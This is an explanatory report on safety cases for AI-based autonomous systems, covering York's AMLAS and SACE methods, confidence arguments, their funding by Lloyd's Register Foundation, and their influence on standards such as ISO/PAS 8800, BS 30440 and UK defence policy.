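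*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an insulin pump example whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Hawkins then adds a fourth hazard, an allergic reaction to the pump's materials, based on experience with earlier pumps. The example still omits electric shock, which appears in a similar pump example that Hawkins co-wrote in 2011. Both examples are simplified for teaching, but a reviewer who compared them would have quickly found the omission.

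The reviewer also asks what would defeat the argument, and Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a report that the same model of mower drove into a pond. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt the link between a claim and its support. For instance, if the mower navigates by satellite and the trial field had no trees, Sn2 is a poor reason to believe G3 in a wooded park, although G3 may still be true.

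The developer can respond to a challenge in five ways:

| Response | Example for the mower |
|---|---|
| Rebut the challenge | Show by testing that the blade guard traps stones |
| Change the system or the argument | Add a bumper switch that stops the blade on contact |
| Add a confidence argument | Explain who labelled the test photographs and how they checked them |
| Add an operational argument | Show that council staff clear the area before mowing |
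| Monitor | Record every emergency stop and look for new hazards |

Hawkins wants developers to challenge their own argument at every level as they write it, and to keep a record of the challenges they have answered. If a long safety case lists no challenges, the developers may not have looked for any.

Finally, the reviewer finds out who has already checked the case, who employed them, whether they could have stopped the sale, and what the company changed as a result of the check. A signature is not much help without these details.

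### Separating safety from confidence

The team's competence is a reason to trust the test results, but it does not stop the blade, so the claim about it, G4, does not belong beside the other two.

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, propose keeping such claims out of the main argument. Under their rule, everything in the safety argument must play a direct part in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. A separate confidence argument explains why the reader should believe the safety argument. The two meet at assurance claim points, the small black marks that also appear on SACE diagrams. Each one sits on a line of the diagram where the author is asking the reader to accept something:

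| Line on the diagram | What the mower's author asks the reader to accept |
|---|---|
| From a claim to the claims below it | Dealing with the listed hazards makes the mower acceptably safe |
| From a claim to its context | The hazard log is complete and correct |
| From a claim to its evidence | The photograph test is trustworthy and suits the claim |

At each point, the author gives reasons for belief, identifies the remaining gaps in knowledge (assurance deficits), and explains why they are acceptable. For the photograph test, the author would have to show that the testers used the right version of the software and that the photographs were suitable. Hawkins and colleagues observe that arguing that evidence is sound is generally easier than arguing that it is appropriate. A reviewer should therefore be wary of a case with many pages on test procedures and very little on whether the test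 was relevant.

In their pump example, they accept the risk that patients might alter the pump partly because nobody has reported this happening. That is a weak reason, because patients who tamper with a pump may well not report it. Their better reason is that the pump's internal checks would probably detect the change and raise an alarm.

Writing a confidence argument for every line of a large diagram may be impractical. Hawkins and colleagues suggest prioritizing the parts of the argument that reduce the greatest risks.

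### Putting a number on confidence

To combine all these judgements into one figure, the reviewer needs to know how the doubts about them are related, which is usually the hardest thing to estimate. Suppose that a safety case needs ten claims to be true and that the reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But it could be as high as 95% if the claims are either all true or all false, or as low as 50% if no two of them can be false at once.

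In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway examined twelve more elaborate techniques. Five use Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of a conclusion from the probabilities of the factors it depends on. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it, which distinguishes disbelief from lack of knowledge. The last uses a weighted average.

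Graydon and Holloway made small changes to the published examples and checked whether the answers remained plausible. They found implausible answers from nine of the techniques, and the other three had no published example that they could use in this way. One test of a Dempster–Shafer technique involved a system with 21 hazards:

| Version of the argument | Score for the main safety claim |
|---|---|
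| Good evidence for every hazard | 0.80 |
| Very poor evidence for one hazard | 0.77 |
| The same poor evidence, with 19 of the other hazards merged into one | 0.08 |

The technique would accept the second version and reject the third, even though the system and evidence are the same in both and only the analyst's division of the hazards differs.

A Bayesian technique had a different fault, in that it gave too little weight to gaps in the hazard analysis. When Graydon and Holloway cut their confidence that the hazard analysis was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. With such a technique, discovering that the mower throws stones would hardly change the calculated confidence in its safety.

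The researchers who proposed these techniques had little evidence that the techniques work. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students, but used their answers both to set up the technique and to test it. Another team surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its technique would make assessments more accurate, but the survey measured only their opinions.

Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique that gives a few bad answers might still work well in most cases. But they put the burden of proof on its proposers, partly because a precise figure can make a guess look like a measurement. Until someone provides that proof, reviewers would do better to list the gaps in words and ask the developer to deal with each one. Reviewers can still use statistics where there is something to count, as with the mower's 200 hours.

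### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the independent inquiry, explained that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes. The crew could not reach that part of the aircraft, which had no automatic fire suppression.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* describe the safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

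Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Hawkins takes this as support for safety cases, if people use them effectively. But a major manufacturer and the ministry itself produced the Nimrod's safety case, and it was worthless even with an independent adviser involved, so a mower company could certainly produce a worthless one too.

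The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Complaints about paperwork have continued in other industries. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* reports that offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long and that very few of the workers they protect will ever read one. In June 2026, ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* announced that the nuclear regulator was rewriting its guidance, after a government review called for a "fundamental reset" of how the industry develops safety cases.

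### Does arguing for safety make people miss danger?

An engineer whose job is to support G2 has a reason to choose tests that the mower will pass. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) makes the best-known criticism of this kind, that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to avoid.

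Hawkins designed the challenge steps partly in response. They should help, but the developers choose the challenges to their own argument and may overlook the same things they missed when writing it, so Hawkins also requires a review by people who did not write the case. Hawkins has illustrated the method only on the simplified pump and says it still needs validation on more complex systems.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any regulation, and Britain introduced safety cases there in response to a disaster.

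### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, all from York, concede in *Safety Cases* that "the evidence base for the value of safety cases is poor". They discuss a 2017 review by Rinehart and colleagues, which extracted seven claims about the benefits of safety cases, for example that they organise information better than conventional methods. The review relied on interviews and on published work that included very little systematic testing. Graydon later turned such claims into testable hypotheses.

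Those tests would be difficult because serious accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases confidential, and few managers would pay to develop the same system twice. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that most other safety methods lack this kind of evidence too. They want to know whether safety cases achieve more than other uses of the same money, such as following detailed technical standards.

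In the BIG argument paper, Habli and colleagues accept that organisations adopt safety cases because the idea seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. They defend the practice as a way of thinking in which people engage with safety openly and continually, and say the document is only part of the practice.

This is a good reply to the complaint about paperwork. It also answers the complaint that teams write safety cases after finishing the design, since a team that thinks this way would start earlier. But it does not answer Leveson's criticism, because an open and committed team can still look mainly for reasons to believe in its own product. It also does not supply the missing evidence, because the effect of safety cases on engineers' thinking is largely untested. And if defenders blame every failure on the team's attitude, no accident could count against the method.

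Researchers could test part of the claim with a modest experiment in which two groups of reviewers get the same evidence about a system with known faults, but only one group gets the safety argument. They would then count the faults each group finds. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also want researchers to observe how engineers develop safety cases in practice. They suggest that developing a safety case may help by improving engineers' understanding of their system, a benefit that automation could remove. If so, a company that lets a language model write its safety case might learn less about its system, even if the document is better.

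### Where AI adds uncertainty

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) describes two features of AI that weaken a safety argument. The system lacks an exact specification, as with the stop-sign detector, and nobody can fully explain how it reaches its outputs. The mower company, for instance, could not say exactly why its detector missed those 40 people.

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, recommends causal models of the system and its environment. These models record what affects what, and they help a team decide what to test and check whether its requirements are complete and consistent.

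Suppose the mower company adds the bumper switch as a backup for the detector, and it rains during 10% of mowing:

| | Dry | Rain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses a person | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Bumper switch fails | 0.1% | 5% | 0.59% |

Rain affects both devices. Working out dry and wet weather separately shows that both fail in about 1 in 990 encounters, while multiplying the averages gives about 1 in 5,800. A causal model with an arrow from rain to each device would show the team why they shouldn't multiply the averages.

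The model can include only causes that somebody has thought of. Burton and colleagues expect some uncertainty to remain whatever the team does, because the systems and their surroundings are so complex, so they want teams to keep revising the argument and to be open about how strong its claims are. The mower company could review its argument after each season by comparing its record of emergency stops with the rates in the table. If the detector missed more people in the rain than expected, the company could stop mowing in wet weather until it had better evidence for G2.

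## Who funds the York work and which standards have used it

One charity has provided much of the funding for York's methods. The evidence that standards bodies have used them ranges from a citation that anyone can look up to brief praise from a partner.

### A charity that owns an engineering company

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity founded in 2012, supports research and education that make life and property safer. Part of its income comes from the profits of its trading arm, Lloyd's Register Group, which sells engineering and technical services. The foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2025* (2025) records 79 grant commitments in a year, worth over £15 million, for projects in 24 countries.

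In 2016 the Foundation reviewed the prospects for robotics and autonomous systems. The review identified the difficulty of assuring and regulating these systems, especially their safety, as one of the biggest obstacles to gaining their benefits. The University of York (2017) cited this finding when it announced the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which John McDermid would lead from January 2018. (The Foundation's current page about the partnership dates the review to 2018, which must be a mistake, since York was already discussing it in 2017.)

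The trading arm could benefit if customers and regulators agree on how to assure autonomous ships and machinery. That is a reason to give extra weight to evidence from users with no connection to York or the Foundation, such as the team that developed the SMIRK emergency brake. It doesn't make York's methods wrong, and anyone can read them for free and look for faults.

### Three figures for the money

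The published figures for the partnership look inconsistent because they cover different periods and contributors.

| Figure | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| £12 million | 2018 to 2023 | The original programme: £10 million from the Foundation and £2 million from York |
| £10 million | From 2024 | The partnership behind the Centre for Assuring Autonomy |
| £13.9 million | 2017 to 2028 | The Foundation's grant to York |

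The dates suggest that the £13.9 million includes the Foundation's original £10 million, so adding all three figures would count some money twice. If so, the grant leaves £3.9 million for the centre, and the other £6.1 million of the centre's £10 million would have to come from York or other partners, perhaps partly as staff time. Neither partner's published figures show the split, so this is an inference. The University of York's *Seeking safety in autonomous systems* describes the original £12 million programme as funded by the Foundation and does not mention the university's own £2 million.

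The original funding was for five years, but the programme ran for six. In spring 2024 York and Lloyd's Register Foundation launched the centre as its successor.

### From quarries to ships and hospitals

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Helping develop the new autonomous world, safely* describes an early demonstrator project with Volvo Construction Equipment that adapted hazard analysis techniques for a semi-automated quarry. Another project built a prototype robot that hangs from the ceiling and helps frail older people at home. In 2019 the programme awarded more than £1.2 million to five projects in fields such as driving, social care and manufacturing, according to the University of York's *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence in robotics* (2019).

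By the end there were 26 projects. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* lists maritime, space and healthcare among their domains. The five awards made in 2019 averaged about £240,000. That can pay for a small team to try a method on a realistic system, but not for years of accident data from a fleet of vehicles.

The centre York now runs with Lloyd's Register Foundation prioritises three domains: maritime, health and social care, and automotive. At the maritime launch in London, Lloyd's Register Foundation found that shipping organisations were interested in autonomy but needed demonstrations and examples before they would trust it. DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy* announces joint work with York that will support two PhD students. DNV sets technical standards for ships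 and checks compliance, so it could put a York method into practice more directly than most research partners.

A narrower focus should make it easier to follow one system from design into service, which few of the early projects did. It also means less attention to machines such as the quarry vehicles, although York still writes most of its guidance for use in any field.

Lloyd's Register Foundation has also widened its interests. It commissioned a second review, on the safe adoption of AI in engineered systems, with findings due by June 2026. The review's subjects include worker safety, environmental sustainability and infrastructure resilience.

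### The 2022 impact review

The programme published a review of its own impact in December 2022, as the original five years of funding were ending. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that independent evaluators did the research, which included thirteen in-depth inquiries. In its summary, the Foundation says that people across the world have used York's guidance and that new standards refer to it.

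Independent evaluators are better than staff assessing their own work, but thirteen inquiries cannot show how the guidance performs in general, particularly if the evaluators chose organisations that had kept using it. A company that gave up AMLAS because it was too expensive would be at least as informative as a satisfied one.

University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* gives totals for the full six years:

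| What York counted | Total | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| People trained | Over 1,000 | How many went on to write or review a safety case |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 169 | Whether engineers used the results |
| Contributions to research, regulatory and standards publications | 14 | How many were standards, and what York changed in them |
| Demonstrator projects | 26 | How many systems entered service |

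Download counts are also a weak measure of use, since a student may download the AMLAS guidance for an essay, while a car maker may download it once and pass it to fifty engineers. A high count shows that many people have heard of the guidance. York could measure its use by counting the safety cases built with AMLAS that companies have submitted to regulators or customers, and recording what the developers changed as a result, though this would not show that the changes prevented accidents.

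### Grading the claims about standards

A citation of AMLAS in a standard is good evidence of influence, because readers can check what the standard uses it for. A shared author is weaker evidence, because someone from York could have shaped the text but may have brought ideas from elsewhere or been overruled. Claims of influence from York, its funder or a partner are weaker still.

| Document | Connection with York | Best available evidence | Position in late 2026 |
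|---|---|---|---|
| BS 30440, on AI in healthcare | The draft cites AMLAS and a paper from a York-funded project | Citation | Current British Standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Simon Burton of York led the project | Shared author | Published, first edition |
| BSI's worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 | Richard Hawkins of York wrote it | Shared author | Published guidance, not a standard |
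| *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles*, from a UK government advisory body | McDermid helped to shape its recommendations | Testimony | Published policy advice from 2022 |

The last entry comes from the news pages of the programme York ran with Lloyd's Register Foundation. Those pages also credit Jack Stilgoe of University College London.

UL 4600, an American standard, also expects the makers of autonomous products to write a safety case. Its first edition came out in 2020, the year before the AMLAS guidance, so the resemblance probably reflects the older tradition that both inherited. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on AI in safety functions, shares many concepts with ISO/PAS 8800, but this does not show that either document took them from York.

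### BS 30440: a citation in a standard with other origins

The British Standards Institution (BSI) wrote BS 30440, *Validation framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within healthcare* (2023), as a set of clauses that an auditor can check. A supplier that passes the audit can receive a certificate, which a hospital can require before buying a product.

Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that the draft referred to the AMLAS guidance and linked to a paper on human factors in healthcare AI from a York demonstrator project. This is the clearest case of a standard using the programme's work, but committees can drop references before publication, so anyone relying on the citation should check the final text.

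A citation is also weak evidence of how much of a standard came from the cited source. York was one of many contributors to BSI's standard for AI in healthcare. BSI's *Champion safety and ethics* traces the standard to work at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust. BSI then brought together a panel from industry, government and healthcare to write it. *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare* (Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues, 2023) gives an overview of the standard. None of the paper's seven authors lists York as an employer, though Mark Sujan also worked on the Welsh ambulance project that York's programme funded.

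### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of a developer

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in 2024. It covers AI in safety-related electrical and electronic systems in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO publishes a PAS, or "publicly available specification", as guidance before a full International Standard is ready, and must replace or withdraw it within six years. ISO/PAS 8800 costs 227 Swiss francs, whereas AMLAS is free.

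The specification adapts two existing standards to AI. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a loose camera cable. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a detector that cannot see a stop sign against low sun. Learned components can have both problems.

ISO says it cannot give detailed requirements for making the remaining risk acceptably low, because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. It focuses instead on helping developers write an assurance argument for their own project. British regulators adopted this goal-based approach after Piper Alpha, and it leaves developers with the similar problem of deciding what would convince a reviewer.

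Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how to apply the specification to the stop-sign detector. The developer has to:

- **Define the inputs.** This covers both the conditions on the road and the format of the data, such as the resolution of the images.
- **Refine the safety requirements.** Each refined requirement must address something specific, such as a requirement from the vehicle's engineers or a possible cause of poor performance. The developer must justify the refinement.
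- **Report shortfalls.** If the detector meets a requirement only in light fog, the vehicle's engineers must be told so that they can restrict the car or add another safeguard.
- **Analyse the data for hazards.** The developer looks for weaknesses in the data set that could lead to a dangerous error, finds their causes and plans countermeasures. For example, if two teams label half-hidden signs differently, the detector may learn to ignore some of them.
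- **Test the component and the complete system.** Every component test needs a pass mark, and the developer must confirm that the original requirements still hold once the detector is in the vehicle.

The developer also has to plan for the vehicle's working life. The specification includes chapters on collecting data from the road, reviewing the argument periodically, and reapproving a model after it is retrained.

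### The life cycle beside AMLAS

The two methods cover much of the same work, though their stages do not line up exactly.

| AMLAS stage | Closest part of ISO/PAS 8800 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Input definition and allocated safety requirements | ISO separates road conditions from data formats |
| 2. Safety requirements | Refined AI safety requirements | ISO also derives requirements from possible causes of poor performance |
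| 3. Data | Data set life cycle | ISO adds a safety analysis of the data and continuing maintenance |
| 4. Learning | Choice of technology, system design and training | ISO also covers backup designs and confidence in the software tools |
| 5. Verification | Testing of AI components | ISO refers developers to specific ways of choosing tests, such as trying values at the limits |
| 6. Deployment | Integration, validation and measures during operation | ISO gives much more attention to the years after release |

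The terminology can confuse a team that uses both AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800. In ISO/PAS 8800, developers use a "validation dataset" to evaluate a model after training. In AMLAS, they use the internal test data for this. Safety engineers normally use "validation" to mean checking that the requirements are right, so a manager who reads that the model "passed validation" could easily think somebody had checked the requirements.

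AMLAS provides an argument pattern for every stage. ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on assurance arguments and an annex with an example that developers do not have to follow. In ISO's draft of August 2024, this annex contains a pattern for supervised learning and uses assurance claim points, which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed to separate the safety argument from the argument for confidence in it. The use of assurance claim points is better evidence of York's influence than Burton's position alone, although the term could have reached the committee through other users of GSN.

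The University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024) confirms that Burton convened ISO's working group and led the project. But a project leader does not decide the text alone, because experts from many countries negotiate it. Hawkins sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's work in this field.

The worked example shows that a developer can fit AMLAS documents into ISO's framework, at least as far as verification. It does not cover deployment or monitoring, where the two methods differ most. Hawkins also helped write AMLAS, so a test by a developer outside York would be more independent.

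### How other researchers use and criticise the specification

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a 2025 case study, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates a battery's remaining charge. It first identifies which parts of the system ISO 26262 still covers and which need the new specification. The study shows that the new specification can be useful for components that don't involve cameras.

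*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) discusses York's two methods and ISO/PAS 8800 as separate ways to build an argument during development. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and not mapping its steps to the ISO standards. Hawkins's example supplies much of that mapping, but the criticism about concentrating on development still stands.

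Both methods have a more serious gap. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. The paper says existing standards do not do this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but can ask a person to take over. AMLAS makes the same assumption in A1.1. SACE gives developers a procedure for dividing up the requirements, but no formula for calculating the targets.

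ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves the vehicle's hazard analysis to other standards. A developer could therefore follow it carefully and still have no requirement about hand-held stop boards if the vehicle's engineers forgot them. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds wider gaps for language models in cars.

### What companies have done with the guidance

York's impact page quotes Lydia Gauerhof, a research engineer at Bosch, who says that AMLAS "has made an important contribution to safety case patterns". Gauerhof worked with York researchers on the pedestrian detector in 2020, and so knows the subject well but is not an outside judge. Their joint paper came out before the AMLAS guidance, so it shows Bosch helping to develop the ideas. Neither the paper nor the quotation shows that Bosch has used AMLAS to approve a product for sale.

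The University of York also says that AMLAS let the wildfire satellite team demonstrate confidence in its models to colleagues and customers. The published safety case supports a weaker claim, because the simulated mission did not show that the model met its limit on false alarms.

More than 100 people attended the centre's first symposium in 2025. University of York's *From Innovation to Assurance* (2025) lists speakers from BAE Systems, DNV, Lloyd's Register, the energy regulator Ofgem and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, though the regulators' presence does not mean they endorse York's guidance. York concluded that organisations adopting the guidance "are finding it valuable". That may be true, but organisations that had tried it and abandoned it were less likely to attend.

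One of the symposium's conclusions was that, before starting AMLAS, engineers should decide whether they need AI at all. This would save some companies a lot of work. For example, if a laser scanner and a simple circuit can stop a robot safely, the company may not need to assure a learned detector for that job.

York's researchers now develop methods, help write standards, support companies that must follow those standards, and advise regulators. Having the same experts in all these roles spreads knowledge quickly in a small field. It also means that when a York method, a standard and a company's safety case agree, the three may not be independent.

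### What following a standard leaves open

Hawkins's example case for ISO/PAS 8800 is well organised but has gaps. It includes documents for the requirements, data, training and verification, and makes clear that it covers only part of the specification and a single round of development. But at least three of its steps need more work.

The limit on false alarms is that, where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means that the component must avoid a false detection in more than 99% of such frames. But a developer could read it as forbidding false detections only when their probability is above 99%, in which case a detector that falsely reported a sign in 98 frames out of 100 would pass.

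The data requirement is also harder to meet than the example suggests. The German data set has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign. If every class had to appear once in each combination of weather, light, obscuration and damage, the number of images needed would be

43 × 1,728 = 74,304

Leaving out the combinations of glare and darkness reduces this to 55,728, which is still more than the whole data set. The synthetic images of heavy rain can fill only part of this gap, so the developer would have to add far more images or explain why the detector does not need them.

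Finally, the example still uses the single accuracy score from the earlier stop-sign case, and a detector can reach that score without meeting all three safety requirements. ISO requires developers to justify their refined requirements, but an assessor who checked only that a justification existed would miss this problem.

An auditor certifying a tool under BS 30440 can check the supplier's evidence against the standard's clauses, but a hospital may later connect the tool to its own systems in a way the supplier never tested, as the prostate cancer project showed. A hospital that requires certification before buying a tool should therefore also ask the supplier which connections and working practices the evidence covers, and test any that are not covered.

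## Dstl and UK defence

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency, contributed to the ideas behind AMLAS. Rob Ashmore of Dstl worked with Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson of York on a survey of ways to assure each step of machine-learning development. Paterson and colleagues write that the survey "provided the initial basis" for AMLAS, which takes its four data properties from the survey. A defence document that resembles AMLAS may therefore draw on the survey rather than on AMLAS.

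### Dstl's biscuit book

Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) is a short guide for non-specialists. Paterson and colleagues list it as defence guidance that AMLAS supported. Its seven references include the survey but not AMLAS, though a Dstl scientist has said that AMLAS had "some influence" on the guide. This is weak evidence that Dstl used AMLAS, because the survey alone could explain most of the guide's resemblance to AMLAS.

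The guide gives three principles for assuring an algorithm, which roughly follow the order of AMLAS.

| Dstl's principle | Closest part of AMLAS |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system needs from the algorithm | Stage 1 |
| Relate the system's requirements to the way developers build the algorithm | Stages 2 to 4 |
| Show that the result is appropriate | Stage 5 |

Under the second principle, Dstl wants developers to choose a loss function that reflects safety. Mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph sign, for instance, should carry a larger penalty than a harmless error. The AI Clinician team did something similar when it added a penalty for dangerous doses.

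For testing, Dstl divides possible inputs into four domains. The input domain is everything the software can accept, including images that make no sense. The operational domain is the inputs that can be expected in use. Two parts of the operational domain need special attention. The failure domain contains inputs such as pictures from a broken camera, and the adversarial domain contains inputs that somebody has altered to cause a mistake. An AMLAS team could use these domains as a checklist when planning stage 5. Dstl also expects testers to find some evidence against the system, and suspects that those who find none have not looked hard enough.

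The guide covers more topics than AMLAS, including computer hardware, groups of interacting systems, and attackers. But it has no argument patterns and doesn't specify how much assurance is enough for a given risk. A project manager could use it to ask a supplier sensible questions, but the supplier would need a more detailed method to answer them.

### Adelard's templates

Dstl also paid for a different method, a 135-page set of safety case templates that the London consultancy Adelard completed in February 2021. The templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor, and changes to the system over time, so they overlap with both AMLAS and SACE.

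The templates use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) instead of GSN. An author can develop an argument in only five ways, called blocks:

- divide a claim into parts
- replace it with a claim about something equivalent
- make a vague claim precise
- calculate or prove a value
- attach evidence

Each step also needs a side claim that explains why the step is valid. Suppose an author starts with "the uncrewed boat keeps clear of other vessels" and refines it to "the boat never passes within 200 metres of another vessel". The side claim is that 200 metres is far enough. A reviewer who knows how slowly the boat turns can challenge that directly. York's assurance claim points serve much the same purpose.

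Bloomfield and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. They divide these into rebutting and undercutting types, as Hawkins later did for challenges to a safety argument. They held two workshops with people from the ministry, Dstl, the United States and Germany to look for defeaters.

Bloomfield and colleagues contrast a template for a will, in which the user only fills in details, with a Microsoft Word template, which leaves the thinking to the user. They wanted engineers to treat theirs as scaffolding and adapt it. AMLAS is closer to the template for a will, and is easier to follow but also easier to complete without thinking.

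Paterson and colleagues object that Adelard's templates do not explain how to link safety work and model development to the safety case. The objection is partly fair. The sensor template covers data and training, but mainly as claims that need support, while AMLAS sets out activities and the documents each one produces. A team could follow AMLAS's activities and use Adelard's defeaters to challenge the results.

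### Who decides that the risk is acceptable

Defence Standard 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's safety standard, does not address AI specifically, but its rules on responsibility still apply. A contractor can write the safety case, but only an "accountable person" can judge whether the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. One accountable person is responsible for buying the system and another for operating it. The person responsible for operation may need a separate safety case if the conditions of use differ from those in the original safety case.

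The ministry's policy on AI is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), Part 1 of JSP 936, applies to everything from autonomous vehicles to personnel software. Several of its compulsory requirements closely resemble steps in York's methods:

| Requirement in JSP 936 | Closest York step |
|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards that AI introduces and report new ones to the system's safety engineers | AMLAS stage 1 |
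| Show that the training algorithm and data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement | AMLAS stages 2 and 3 |
| Keep separate data for training, testing and verification | AMLAS stage 3 |
| Demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside the operating context | SACE stage 7 |

JSP 936 cites the survey by Ashmore and the York researchers as its source for the four data properties. It does not name AMLAS or SACE, so a contractor can use either method or a different one. The ministry states that a project must not use AI if the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk.

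Every use of AI needs an ethical risk rating, which determines who must approve it:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a very senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A central body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The main organisation responsible, which may delegate the decision |

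The rating depends on the risk that remains when the controls work as intended. Suppose a drone project would have a major risk without its safety monitor and a moderate one with it. If the team overestimates the monitor, the project will not reach the central committee, whose members might have noticed the mistake. Somebody outside the project should therefore check the evidence for any control that lowers the rating.

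Each main defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must give an annual statement of ethical assurance. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* says all the major organisations have now appointed one of these officers.

When the ministry issued JSP 936, it called the policy an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, the handbook includes templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and limits, and for similar records of the whole system. The ministry committed to reviewing the policy at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

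### Where the rules name AMLAS

The clearest official link to York comes from military aviation. The Military Aviation Authority (2024) noted that aviation lacked the specific standards needed to certify safety-critical AI. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) named AMLAS among four sources of guidance for applicants to consider. The others are the European aviation regulator's AI roadmap, a process standard that two industry bodies are still writing, and a set of objectives from the Safety-Critical Systems Club.

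The club's objectives describe what assurance of an autonomous system should achieve, and some deal specifically with machine learning. An applicant could use them to check whether a safety case built with AMLAS is missing anything.

The notice is good evidence that a regulator considers AMLAS relevant, but it does not make AMLAS compulsory or guarantee approval. Applicants for aircraft certification should still submit their proposed approach to the regulator for agreement.

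The Military Aviation Authority recommends that early projects use supervised learning and freeze the model before it enters service. York designed AMLAS for these conditions. The regulator also suggests adding safety monitors built with conventional methods, and warns that systems that adapt during use would be very hard to certify.

### Cameras and collision avoidance at sea

At least one defence supplier, Thales UK, has tried to fit its work to AMLAS. Murali (2026), a product safety engineer at the company, described work on naval camera systems in *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, presented at a conference in April 2026.

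The framework requires stricter assurance as people hand over more control. For example, a camera that suggests targets to an operator would need less evidence than one that acts while the operator only supervises. It also includes health monitoring, watchdogs (devices that detect when a program has stopped responding) and the ability to keep working after a fault.

The work described in the talk adds two methods to AMLAS for finding hazards. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe interactions between people, software and equipment. The approach in the car standard ISO 21448 looks for hazards that can arise even when nothing malfunctions. The outline of the talk gives no test results, so it is evidence of interest in AMLAS but not evidence that the camera is safer.

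Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, argue that AMLAS is not yet suited to the most demanding safety functions. Groom used to be the Defence Maritime Regulator, so the criticism comes from someone with experience of approving such vessels. They want more detailed methods for analysing the risks of AI components and setting numerical requirements. They also want AMLAS to deal with mistakes across a system's whole life. (They wrongly describe large language models as part of its focus.)

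IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels of rigour. At the third level, equipment in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a team would need about 30 million hours without a failure, or roughly 3,400 years on one ship. AMLAS does not explain how to show such a low failure rate without that much testing.

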